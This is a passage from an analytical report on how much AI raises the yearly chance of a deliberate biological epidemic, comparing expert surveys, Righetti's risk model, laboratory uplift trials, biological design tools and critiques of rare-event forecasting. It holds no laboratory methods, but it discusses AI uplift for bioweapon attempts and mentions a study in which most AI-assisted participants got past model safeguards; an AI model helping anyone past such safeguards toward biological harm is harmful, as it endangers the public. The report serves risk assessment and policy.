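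Their answers amount to about 0.2 percentage points of added yearly risk for each 10-point rise in the success rate with AI. Righetti's model gives about 0.3 percentage points for a 10-point gain among science graduates alone, and about 0.9 for his full scenario, in which AI also helps other people and makes more of them willing to try.

The respondents did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Only a quarter expected more than 15% by 2030.

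These forecasts deserve some caution. Respondents to the Institute's earlier survey greatly underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, while respondents to this one overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. After learning they were too optimistic, people may also overcorrect, especially if AI's wrong advice in 2025 was a temporary fault. Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less prone to it.

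### Which thresholds AI has reached

The table lists yearly probabilities for three conditions. The probabilities refer to different events, so they don't form a single scale.

| Condition | Probability if AI meets it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% (median expert, for 2028) | o3 met it in 2025 |
| AI raises graduates' laboratory success by 10 points, and judges find their plans satisfactory | 1.05% (Righetti, lone actors only) | Not shown; the Active Site trial found −1.4 points |
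| In a repeat trial, 25% succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% (median forecaster, for 2028) | Not shown; 5.2% succeeded with AI in 2025 |

There is now little doubt that AI models meet the VCT condition. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists. But the novices who gained so little in the laboratory had access to o3, the first model to meet the condition. This weakens the interpretation of the 1.5% estimate that a high score is dangerous because it helps beginners succeed at laboratory work. The result is less relevant to people who can already do such work and could judge the advice they get.

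It is still unknown whether newer models meet the laboratory condition. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The lack of a result is not evidence that these models would fail to meet the condition.

The most relevant evidence on plans concerns experts. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic asked biologists to draw up attack plans with Mythos, one of its strongest models, and that evaluators found flaws in even the best. People with PhDs worked faster and wrote better experimental plans with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone, but every plan contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. These results make it less likely that AI has met Righetti's condition, but they don't rule it out, because the condition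 is about graduates with less training and uses a different marking scheme.

Developers' own classifications can seem to contradict the evidence above. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats its threshold for non-novel weapons as reached.

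Saying that a model's serious help to novices can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying a trial has shown it. A company that thinks there is a 10% chance that its model gives such help may apply the same classification as one that thinks the chance is 90%, because missing a real danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit from AI, but its interval also includes a success rate more than two and a half times as high with AI as without it, and a cautious company could not dismiss that possibility.

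The classification therefore doesn't mean that Righetti's 1.05% scenario applies. That scenario requires a measured gain and assumes no new safeguards, whereas the classification is meant to trigger them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of the time, but few of them used Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced stricter protection.

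## What biological design tools add to the estimates

The trials with novices tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work that trained scientists can already do. Biological design tools matter mainly because they might let skilled people do things they can't do now. In the six-factor model, that would raise the take-off probability and the number of deaths, even if the number of capable people stayed the same.

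Language models could raise the death toll too. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which introduced the term "biological design tools", notes that language models might spread misinformation that hampers the response to an outbreak. Design tools might lower the death toll, because researchers also use them to develop vaccines.

### Adding virus discovery to the model

In his first AI scenario, Righetti assumes that AI helps people with laboratory work and planning. In his second, he adds a capability he calls virus discovery. AI meets the threshold for this capability if a team of experts produces a design in a secure setting and most judges on a panel appointed by the US national security community think the design is likely to be comparable to COVID-19. Righetti interprets this judgment as a better than one-in-three chance that R0 is above 1.

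Righetti says that the capability in the scenario might come from a design tool, a language model that brings together existing sensitive information, or some technology other than AI.

| | First scenario | With virus discovery |
|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Take-off probability | 20% (10% to 40%) | 30% (10% to 60%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 10 million (0.1 to 100 million) |
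| Annual probability | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%) |
| Median simulated deaths per year | 14,000 | 52,000 |

Righetti doesn't derive the 30%, but his threshold leads to a similar number. A one-in-three chance that the agent can spread, multiplied by his 80% chance that it then does, gives 27%.

Raising the take-off probability from 20% to 30% should multiply the annual probability by 1.5, from 1.05% to about 1.6%. The simulations give only 1.3%, probably because Righetti enters ranges instead of single values. If the ranges are lognormal, the median take-off probability rises only from 20% to about 24%, which would raise the annual probability to about 1.3%.

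The same reasoning explains the deaths. A lognormal distribution with an interval of 0.1 to 100 million has a median of 3.2 million, not 10 million. This is about three times the median in the first scenario. Together with the higher take-off probability, it nearly quadruples the yearly deaths, as in the simulations. The mean is again higher than the median, at about 210,000 deaths a year if the simulated deaths are roughly lognormal.

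Compared with the baseline, the second scenario adds 50,000 deaths a year, which Righetti values at about $440 billion. In his conclusion, he writes that virus discovery signals an additional rise of about 1 percentage point in the annual probability. But his tables show a rise of only 0.25 points over the first scenario, so the 1 point must be the total rise from the baseline.

### What the annual probability hides

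The annual probability rises by 1.15 percentage points from the baseline to the second scenario, and virus discovery accounts for 0.25 points (22%) of that increase. Median simulated deaths rise by 50,000 a year, of which virus discovery accounts for 38,000 (76%). The annual probability alone therefore understates how much virus discovery matters.

If every release became an epidemic, the annual probability would be about 5%, five times that of the first scenario. A higher take-off probability can't raise it beyond that, but the death toll is limited only by the world's population.

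A higher death threshold would reveal more of the change. The table is a hand calculation that assumes lognormal death tolls with Righetti's intervals.

| Deaths in the epidemic | First scenario | With virus discovery | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 1.05% | 1.3% | 1.2 times |
| Over 100,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 times |
| Over 10 million | 0.05% | 0.38% | 7 times |
| Over 100 million | 0.0005% | 0.065% | About 120 times |

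The last row depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, so the factor of 120 is very uncertain. But the second row shows that the effect would be almost as hard to see with the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 100,000 deaths as with Righetti's threshold of 10,000.

Virus discovery's share of the added deaths also depends on the order in which the steps are added. Without the laboratory and planning help, virus discovery would raise median deaths from 2,000 to about 7,400 a year, assuming the same multiplier. Adding the other help afterwards would account for the remaining 44,600 added deaths. Virus discovery contributes 76% of the added deaths if it comes last and 11% if it comes first. Both shares are valid because most of the 50,000 added deaths require both kinds of help.

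### What the reviewers thought

The six subject experts who reviewed the model also expected a small increase in probability and a large one in deaths. When they added virus discovery, their median annual probability rose from 0.6% to 0.8% (0.09% to 7.2%). Their median for deaths rose from 7,000 to 68,000 a year, with a range of 3,000 to 1.1 million. They expected half as many deaths as Righetti did without virus discovery, but more than he did with it.

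The nearly tenfold rise may overstate how much a typical expert changed her estimate. With six answers, the median is the average of the middle two, so one large revision can change it a lot.

Some reviewers gave reasons for a large effect. One wrote that if the new virus had a 20% chance of causing a global pandemic, the take-off probability would increase dramatically. That reviewer must have started from a probability well below Righetti's baseline of 20%. Another raised the estimated death toll because COVID-19 killed more people than most modern pandemics.

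Others saw less reason to change their estimates. One thought that an agent already known to science met the threshold. Another thought that an AI system able to teach the laboratory work could already help with discovery, so saw little difference between the scenarios. These two may have been just as worried about the total risk, but their original estimates already included some of it. A third expected a vaccine to arrive sooner if scientists knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start.

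One reviewer asked how a similar virus could kill 2.5 times as many people as COVID-19. Righetti estimates that COVID-19 caused about 20 million excess deaths, twice the toll he assumes here, so the reviewer may have used a lower COVID-19 death count or seen a different number in the draft.

The reviewers provide the only outside check on this scenario. Righetti writes that the Forecasting Research Institute's larger survey gave a roughly similar result, but according to the appendix he cites, the survey had no equivalent question.

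### Whether only specialists can use the tools

The threshold for virus discovery tests what a team of experts can do, but Righetti applies the higher take-off probability and death toll to everyone in the model, including people without a science degree.

The assumption that all capable attackers could benefit from virus discovery accounts for most of the increase. Biology PhDs make up about 21% of the capable attackers in the first scenario. If virus discovery helped only them, the annual probability would rise from 1.05% to about 1.10% instead of 1.3%, and the added deaths would fall by about four fifths. One reviewer expected molecular biologists with doctorates to cause a hundred to a thousand times as much harm as STEM graduates, which also suggests that the groups should have different death tolls.

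Design tools have usually required specialist knowledge, but a language model might supply some of it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested this at RAND. They asked agents built on seven language models to choose suitable tools for various tasks and then operate two of them.

Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but many scored between 30% and 70% on questions set in a realistic project. The agents could often operate the two tools, but most made mistakes in at least some attempts. Agents frequently took a reasonable approach and then failed because of a single error.

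The agents also didn't reliably do better when the instructions contained more biological detail. Lee and colleagues infer that even biology experts may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. That could narrow the gap between experts and everyone else, though partly because experts would also struggle to get consistent results.

The study may underestimate what a person could achieve with an agent, because nobody corrected the agents' mistakes. The best-protected models also refused many requests, and the researchers didn't try to get around the refusals. But the study may also overestimate it, because the researchers gave the agents preinstalled tools and never tested whether the designs worked. There was no human comparison group, so the scores don't measure uplift, and a novice might have done nearly as well without an agent, or much worse.

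The results weaken the assumption that only specialists can operate design tools, but they don't show that a novice could judge the output or carry out the laboratory work that follows. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum says only that recent evaluations support the concern that agents may reduce the expertise required. Limiting the effect to PhDs in the model now looks too strict, but nobody has evidence for applying the full increase to everyone else.

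### Peppin against Brent and McKelvey

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and twelve colleagues reviewed the public evidence and found that the threat models were often speculative and the methods for testing them immature. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate one.

They first argue that biological design tools perform worse than their reputation suggests. Even a celebrated system for predicting protein structures produced structures that gave poorer results in drug research than those measured by experiment. Second, they expect the tools to improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI, because biological data is expensive to produce and often private. They also argue that using the tools effectively requires skill, materials and staff, which would limit the danger mainly to states and other sophisticated users.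 They knew of no case in which anyone had used such a tool to cause real harm.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because the record covers only a few years. Even at Righetti's 1.3% a year, the chance of three years without an epidemic is 96%. The argument about performance is stronger, but it dates from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the shortcomings may no longer exist. The RAND results are directly relevant to the argument about skill, but only to the part about operating software.

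Limiting the danger to skilled people also lowers the estimate less than expected. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make a dangerous agent, a third of Righetti's 89,000. If all 30,000 were as likely to attempt an attack as Righetti's PhDs, his model would still give a baseline of 0.12% to 0.18% a year, depending on whether the 30,000 figure already accounts for obstacles outside the laboratory.

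A sceptic also has to consider small chances of a large effect. She might think there is only a 10% chance that AI provides virus discovery, but accept the rest of Righetti's first scenario. Virus discovery would then add only 0.025 percentage points to her annual probability of an epidemic, but about 3,800 deaths a year, nearly twice his baseline. The death figure is approximate because his figures are medians. Peppin and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to dismiss such possibilities outright, and they recommend paying more attention to specialised biological models than to general-purpose ones.

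Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about language models. They argue that safety assessments give a false sense of security because they exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge and rely on inadequate tests. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb, and argue that language models can describe what makes such a project succeed. They questioned three models from 2024, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that language models could already help motivated people develop biological weapons.

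Brent and McKelvey's example shows that a determined person can sometimes learn a demanding practical skill alone. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who fail rarely become case studies. Making an explosive is also different from working with living material, and accurate answers don't guarantee success in a laboratory. In Active Site's trial, novices with newer models did no better on the core tasks than those with only the internet. But Brent and McKelvey focus on highly motivated people. If one person in a hundred is as determined as the person in their example, a group of 77 would contain fewer than one on average.

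Brent and McKelvey tested no design tools, so their findings don't resolve Peppin and colleagues' doubts about whether the tools work. The two papers conflict most directly on tacit knowledge, which affects how many people could make what a tool designs. If Peppin and colleagues are right, better designs would mostly help the small group who already have the skills. If Brent and McKelvey are right, far more people could use the designs, and Righetti has better reason to apply the increase to every group.

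### Why there is no separate yearly figure

No survey or model from 2025 or 2026 seems to give a separate yearly probability for design tools, though a limited search may have missed one. The Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% is conditional on language-model capabilities. Righetti's estimate for virus discovery comes closest. In it, AI help with discovery adds 0.25 percentage points if AI also helps with laboratory work and planning, and about 0.04 points if it doesn't. Both figures cover only lone actors and include discovery by means other than design tools.

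It is hard to decide what forecasters should assume about design tools, because there is no score for them as simple as those for language models. A survey can ask what a given language model score on a test such as the VCT would mean. Lee and colleagues cite an index of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019, which perform many different functions. Nobody can safely confirm the most worrying result by experiment, so Righetti's threshold relies on a panel's judgement.

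Forecasters also have no past attacks with design tools to learn from. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends that expert panels on biological risk include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. It also recommends training participants in calibration (matching their confidence to how often they are right) and recording their disagreements in a structured way. Even a well-run panel would have trouble checking the evidence, because Righetti withholds part of his reasoning about take-off and RAND withholds its full list of tools.

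Righetti's model also leaves out states, which may have the most to gain from tools that raise the maximum harm an attack could cause. As AI agents learn to operate design tools, forecasters will have to decide whether an attack that used both a language model and a design tool counts towards the model or the tool.

A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking for the annual probability of epidemics above several death thresholds, such as 100,000 and 10 million. It could ask about lone actors and states separately, and repeat each question for design tools alone, language models alone and both together.

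## How far apart the estimates fall

Most published baselines are between 0.1% and 0.7% a year, and most figures that assume more capable AI are between 0.6% and 3%. The people who produced these figures disagree much more widely than these ranges show.

The table lists the estimates that have a stated method and can be expressed as a chance per year. In the first column, "same" means the same respondents or model as in the row above. "Any human cause" includes accidents, though this is only probable for the 2025 survey.

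| Source and date | Event | AI condition | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar's survey, 2005 | Major terrorist attack, no stated threshold | None | 2.1% | – | – | Five-year answers from 0 to over 75% |
| Count since 1945, Jeffreys prior | Deliberate, any actor, over 10,000 deaths | None | 0.6% | – | – | 0.0025% to 2.4% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law, 2017 | Biological or chemical terrorism, over 100,000 deaths | None | 0.3% | – | – | – |
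| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory estimate, 2017 | Global pandemic from one kind of research, accident or misuse | None | – | – | – | 0.016% to 0.8% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Attack by any actor, over 100,000 deaths | None stated | 0.67% | – | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2025 | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | Matches top virologists on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 | – |
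| Same | Same | Half of non-experts can synthesise a virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 | – |
| Same | Same | Combined scenario | 0.3% | 2.3% | 7.7 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2025 | Same | Matches top virologists on the VCT | 0.38% | 0.7% | 1.8 | – |
| Same | Same | Combined scenario | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | – |
| Righetti, 2025 | Lone actor, over 10,000 deaths | Laboratory and planning help | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 | 0.02–1.4% → 0.15–12.75% |
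| Same | Same | Virus discovery as well | 0.15% | 1.3% | 8.7 | 0.02–1.4% → 0.17–14.63% |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers, 2025 | Same | Laboratory and planning help | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 | 0.01–1% → 0.1–3.3% |
| The six experts among them | Same | Laboratory and planning help | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 | 0.01–1% → 0.08–4.3% |
| Same | Same | Virus discovery as well | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4 | 0.01–1% → 0.09–7.2% |
| Parry and colleagues, after August 2025 | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Repeat trial: 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 | Middle half of baseline answers: 0.005–1% |
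| Same | Same | Repeat trial: half succeed with AI | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3 | Same |

The combined-scenario figures and the 2025 superforecasters' answers come from a secondary account of the survey, so they are less certain than the rest.

The table omits Walsh's success rates and the MOCET scores because neither includes its own estimate of how often people attempt an attack. Righetti notes that efforts to turn AI test results into estimates of risk have been limited.

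### Moving to a common death threshold

Righetti counts epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths, while the surveys use a threshold of 100,000. He doesn't convert his result to the surveys' threshold, but one can do so from his distribution of deaths if one assumes that the distribution is the same for every kind of attacker, with or without AI.

An appendix to Righetti's report lists that distribution as lognormal, but the main text describes it as a Pareto distribution (a power law) with a faster decline after about a million deaths. The difference matters a great deal because a power law puts far more epidemics near the bottom of the range.

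| Assumed distribution of deaths | Share above 100,000 | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, with Righetti's interval | 95% | 0.14% | 1.0% |
| Historical curve from Marani and colleagues | 54% | 0.08% | 0.57% |
| Pure power law, five times rarer per tenfold rise | 20% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

The first row matches his model most closely, since his simulations seem to have used the lognormal distribution. The ratio is seven in every row because the same share multiplies both figures.

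Adjusting for who causes the epidemic is harder. Righetti thought his 0.15% was close to the 2025 survey's 0.3%, and suggested that part of the gap came from laboratory accidents, which he had left out. He compared his AI scenario with the survey result he considered nearest, a rise from 0.3% to about 2% (presumably from the combined scenario), and called the two largely similar.

The similarity is puzzling, because his event is only part of the survey's. If an expert accepts his 0.14% for lone actors and the survey's 0.3% for all causes, 0.16% is left for states, organised groups and accidents. (The XPT superforecasters put attacks by states alone at about 0.5%.) With AI, the figure for lone actors is 1.0% and the total is 2.3%, which leaves 1.3%, so the risk from the other causes would also have to rise eightfold. That is strange if AI mainly helps novices, as the scenario assumes. The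 survey's experts may have expected larger groups to gain as much as lone actors, or they may have read the scenario as a sign of rapid AI progress in general.

The comparison changes again if the means of Righetti's simulations are used instead of the medians. For events with more than 100,000 deaths, the means are roughly 0.33% without AI and 2.5% with it. The risk from lone actors alone would then be slightly higher than the median surveyed expert's estimate of the total risk, both with and without AI, although Righetti's headline figures are lower than the survey's.

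### Similar medians, very different answers

Apart from Lugar's survey, which had no death threshold, the central baselines in the table differ by a factor of about seven at most. The central figures with AI differ by a factor of five, even though they are based on different assumptions about AI.

The ranges are far wider. The top of Righetti's 90% interval is 70 times the bottom for the baseline and 85 times for the AI scenario. For his reviewers' baseline, the top is 100 times the bottom. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of the answers alone spans a factor of 200.

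Righetti's range describes one person's uncertainty, while Parry and colleagues' describes disagreement between people. The reviewers' range mixes the two, because Righetti took the median of their lower bounds and the median of their upper bounds. A reviewer whose whole range lay below 0.01% would hardly affect the combined range. Righetti writes that the uncertainty within each group of reviewers was much larger than the differences between the groups.

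Groups can give similar median estimates even when their members disagree widely. In the survey, the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200. If the answers in a large population followed a lognormal distribution with that spread, the median of 77 answers drawn from it would be within a factor of three of the population's median 95% of the time. Two panels of that size would therefore often report similar medians, although two people picked from them would typically differ by more than a factor of ten. The studies also share some of their evidence, which should bring their medians even closer.

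The agreement between the medians suggests that another survey that asked similar people a similar question would probably give a similar median. It is weak evidence about whether any particular expert is right.

### Percentage points and ratios

The ratios in the table range from 1.8 to 8.7, partly because they assume different AI capabilities. When AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, the ratio is between six and eight for the survey's experts, its superforecasters, Righetti and his eleven reviewers. The exception is the six experts among those reviewers, whose ratio is three. When the condition is a written test or laboratory success alone, every ratio is five or less.

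Two of the surveys asked for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic if AI enabled about half of non-experts to succeed in the laboratory. The median answers were 1.25% and 1.3%, both up from a baseline of 0.3%. The laboratory tasks differed, since the later question referred to a repeat of Active Site's trial with a harmless virus, and some people may have answered both surveys. Even so, among the table's questions about nearly the same thing, these two produced the closest answers.

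People who disagree about the baseline can still agree on how much AI multiplies it. Suppose one forecaster puts the baseline at 0.01% and another at 1%, and both think AI would triple the chance that an attempt succeeds. If nothing else changes, their estimates rise to 0.03% and 3%, so the first expects AI to add 0.02 percentage points of risk and the second expects it to add 2 points.

The same thing happens in Righetti's model. If intent were ten times lower in every group, AI would raise the annual probability from 0.016% to 0.11%, which is still a sevenfold increase but adds only about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. The take-off probability also cancels out of the ratio, provided that AI doesn't change it. Differences in intent between groups do affect the ratio. Someone who thinks biology PhDs are no more likely to attack than other science graduates gets a much higher ratio and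 almost the same increase in percentage points.

In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti listed reference probabilities, including 5% a year for a pandemic with 100,000 deaths and 1% a year for one the size of COVID-19. If the 5% is for natural pandemics, the survey's fivefold rise in human-caused risk, from 0.3% to 1.5%, would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths from any cause by about a fifth, from 5.3% to 6.4%.

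### How to combine the answers

A group's estimate depends on how one combines its members' answers. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. The highest answer alone contributes 2 percentage points of the mean. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is 0.31%.

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
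|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.3% | 0.31% | 2.3% |
| Highest is 20% instead of 10% | 0.3% | 0.36% | 4.3% |
| Lowest is 0.0001% instead of 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.12% | 2.3% |

The mean is sensitive to the highest answer, but the lowest barely affects it. The geometric mean is sensitive to both. It is zero if any expert answers zero, and a single expert can lower it a lot by answering one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, a difference that almost nobody can justify with evidence.

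The median is best for reporting what a typical expert thinks or checking whether two groups differ. The geometric mean is useful for finding the right order of magnitude when each expert's estimate is probably off by some unknown factor and is as likely to be too high as too low.

The mean is usually better for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a programme would halve the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills a million people. It would save an average of 1,500 lives a year if the risk started at 0.3%, and about 11,400 if it started at the mean of 2.3%. The second figure is correct if a funder cannot tell which of the five experts is right and gives each an equal chance.

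But a funder often has a way to tell. If the five answers are estimates of a constant yearly rate of deliberate epidemics before AI, the 80 years without a confirmed one are strong evidence against the expert who said 10%. Weighting each answer by how likely those 80 years would be if it were correct lowers the mean from 2.3% to 0.25%, slightly below the median. This would be unfair to an expert who had a reason to expect a higher rate in the future than in the past.

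The figures with AI can't be corrected this way, because there is no record of years in which AI had the stated abilities. Someone who uses the mean of those figures has to rely on argument to decide how seriously to take the highest answers.

The published surveys don't give enough detail to calculate a mean, but the quartiles from Parry and colleagues' survey show that its mean was at least about 0.33%, because a quarter of the answers were 1% or more and another quarter were between 0.3% and 1%. A few high answers could have made the mean several times larger. The geometric mean was probably below the median of 0.3%, because the lower quartile is one-sixtieth of the median, while the upper quartile is only about three times the median.

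Some decisions don't require any of these averages. A government that has a rule to act when the yearly risk reaches 1% may want to know how many experts think the risk is that high. Two of the five in the example do, as did about a quarter of those in the survey.

### The disagreements that matter most

Righetti's model can show which disagreements most affect the result. Each row in the table below changes one factor and keeps the others at his central values. The rows are ordered by their effect on the AI scenario, and the results are hand calculations.

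| Factor | Values tried | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Ten times lower to ten times higher in every group | 0.016% to 1.6% | 0.11% to 11% |
| Take-off probability | 2% to 38% | 0.016% to 0.31% | 0.11% to 2.1% |
| Novices' laboratory success | See below | 0.12% to 0.27% | 0.32% to 3.6% |
| Operational success | Righetti's 90% range | 0.09% to 0.29% | 0.5% to 2.8% |
| Number of actors | Righetti's 90% range | 0.05% to 0.40% | 0.5% to 2.4% |

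Intent is by far the largest source of uncertainty. Righetti's own range for intent extends a factor of ten in each direction, both for PhDs and for science graduates. He also attributes the width of his intervals mainly to uncertainty about PhDs' intent and, for deaths, to the small chance of an enormous epidemic.

Even that range may be too narrow. An appendix to Righetti's report averages the results of two methods for estimating intent, and puts a given person's chance of seriously pursuing such an attack in a year at about one in a billion. That is a thirtieth of the rate his model uses for science graduates. Even the top of the appendix's range, one in 50 million, is below the model's central value. If the rate of one in a billion applied to everyone, the baseline would be about 0.0025% a year, about a sixtieth of the published figure. Righetti doesn't explain the difference, and the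 appendix may date from an earlier draft.

Righetti's reviewers also disagreed about who would want to attack. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, for instance because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. Righetti sides with those two, and his baseline depends heavily on that choice.

The range for take-off is based on either a 5% or a 95% chance that a suitable agent is already known. With Righetti's range of 10% to 40% instead, this factor would change the result only fourfold and would rank last in the table.

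Novices' success rate in the laboratory hardly affects the baseline anywhere in Righetti's range, because so few novices succeed without AI. It matters much more in the AI scenario, where the yearly probability is 0.32% if AI gives novices no help in the laboratory and 3.6% if it enables half of science graduates to succeed. Both figures are based on Righetti's assumptions that AI doubles PhDs' success rate and makes more novices willing to try.

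Researchers can narrow this disagreement by running more trials. Righetti expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other factors, although he thinks government agencies with private information may have more ways to reduce it.

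## How far estimates of so rare an event can be trusted

Some risk analysts doubt that experts should estimate attackers' intent as a probability at all. Their objection is older than the debate about AI.

### Attackers who adapt

Decomposition models like Righetti's resemble probabilistic risk assessment, a method that goes back to studies of nuclear reactor accidents. But unlike a reactor valve, a terrorist may study the defences and then choose where, when and whether to attack.

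The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this method in 2006 to rank biological threats, with experts supplying probabilities for terrorists' decisions. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It reported mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to using experts' guesses about terrorists' choices as inputs, and recommended that analysts instead work out what terrorists would probably do from what they want and know. The Council advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

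*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how the method can go wrong. Brown had sat on the Council's committee, so the two critiques aren't independent. In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with 60%. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000 or the toll of both to 200,000. Plan B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender protects only against B.

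But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Protecting against B alone saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct given what he knew, but relying on them led him to the worse decision.

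Past success rates can mislead in a similar way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, yet B was easier for skilled and unskilled attackers alike. Skilled attackers succeeded at B 91% of the time and at A 50%, while unskilled attackers succeeded at B 10% of the time and at A 5%. A had the higher overall rate because nearly all the skilled attackers had chosen it. Righetti's success rates for past plots and heists have the same weakness, since they partly reflect who chose to attempt what, and AI could change that.

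DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the Council's review by arguing that the Council had no grounds for rejecting the whole assessment, because risk experts disagreed about the method. DHS added that its intelligence analysts had already considered how terrorists think when estimating the probabilities. It also argued that the Council's alternative wrongly assumed terrorists could reliably tell which option would do the most damage, when even the US government can't always do so. In a later exchange, Brown and Cox answered that such expert probabilities may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts don't.

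Most of this dispute is about choosing between defences, which requires predicting which attack comes next. Righetti and the surveys estimate the total chance of an epidemic, so an attacker who switches from one plan to another affects their estimates less. But they depend more than DHS did on how often people try, because nobody can calculate a yearly probability without that number. DHS could rank threats against each other without it, and the Council advised DHS to drop the stage of its model that estimated how often terrorist groups start an attack, calling it a "distracting embellishment".

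Adaptation could also change the estimated effect of AI. In his AI scenario, Righetti doubles intent for everyone except PhDs. By a hand calculation from his central values, the annual probability would be about 5% instead of 1.05% if everyone's willingness to try rose in proportion to their chance of success in the laboratory. The Council's criticism applies here because the doubling is a chosen input. A model of how people respond to better odds would be preferable in principle, but there is hardly any evidence about would-be attackers on which to base it.

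### Waiting for an answer

Weather forecasters learn quickly whether their 30% forecasts of rain are about right. Checking a yearly probability of 0.3% or 1.5% in the same way would take longer than a lifetime. The table shows how strongly a run of years without a human-caused epidemic would favour the lower figure, if each rate stayed constant.

| Years without an event | Chance at 0.3% a year | Chance at 1.5% a year | Likelihood ratio |
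|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 86% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 86% | 47% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 74% | 22% | 3.4 |
| 250 | 47% | 2.3% | 21 |

The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after 50 years without an epidemic, give the lower rate a 65% probability. The surveys asked only about 2028, and if that year passes without an epidemic, the person's probability for the lower rate should rise from 50% to 50.3%.

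A single epidemic would be much more informative. An epidemic is five times as likely in any given year at the higher rate, so it would take about 133 years without one to offset that evidence. But people would argue about whether the epidemic was human-caused, as they do about COVID-19, and AI would have changed long before anyone could learn much from the count.

The Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether models could anticipate catastrophic terrorism. In *Rare Events* (2009), JASON concluded that it is "simply not possible" to validate predictive models of events that have not occurred, and that nobody should rely on unvalidated models. It rejected the argument that the urgency of the threat justified lower scientific standards.

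JASON thought the problem could be partly avoided by testing a model on small, frequent events and extrapolating to large ones. Using published data on deaths in terrorist attacks, it calculated a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, anywhere in the world, within ten years. It then listed reasons to doubt that figure. The rate of attacks may change, and the curve fitted to the data probably mixes several kinds of attack. A rare kind that is missing from the data could also be far more likely than the curve implies. Biological attacks may well be such a kind, and JASON asked how anyone would know that a large one belonged to the same distribution as the small ones.

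Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster's track record also can't show whether her estimates of rare events are accurate. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Both know every true probability, but the second gives 1% whenever it is lower than that. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to give the first a 95% chance of scoring better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A superforecaster's good record on elections and wars therefore tells us little about whether her estimate of 0.3% should have been 0.03%.

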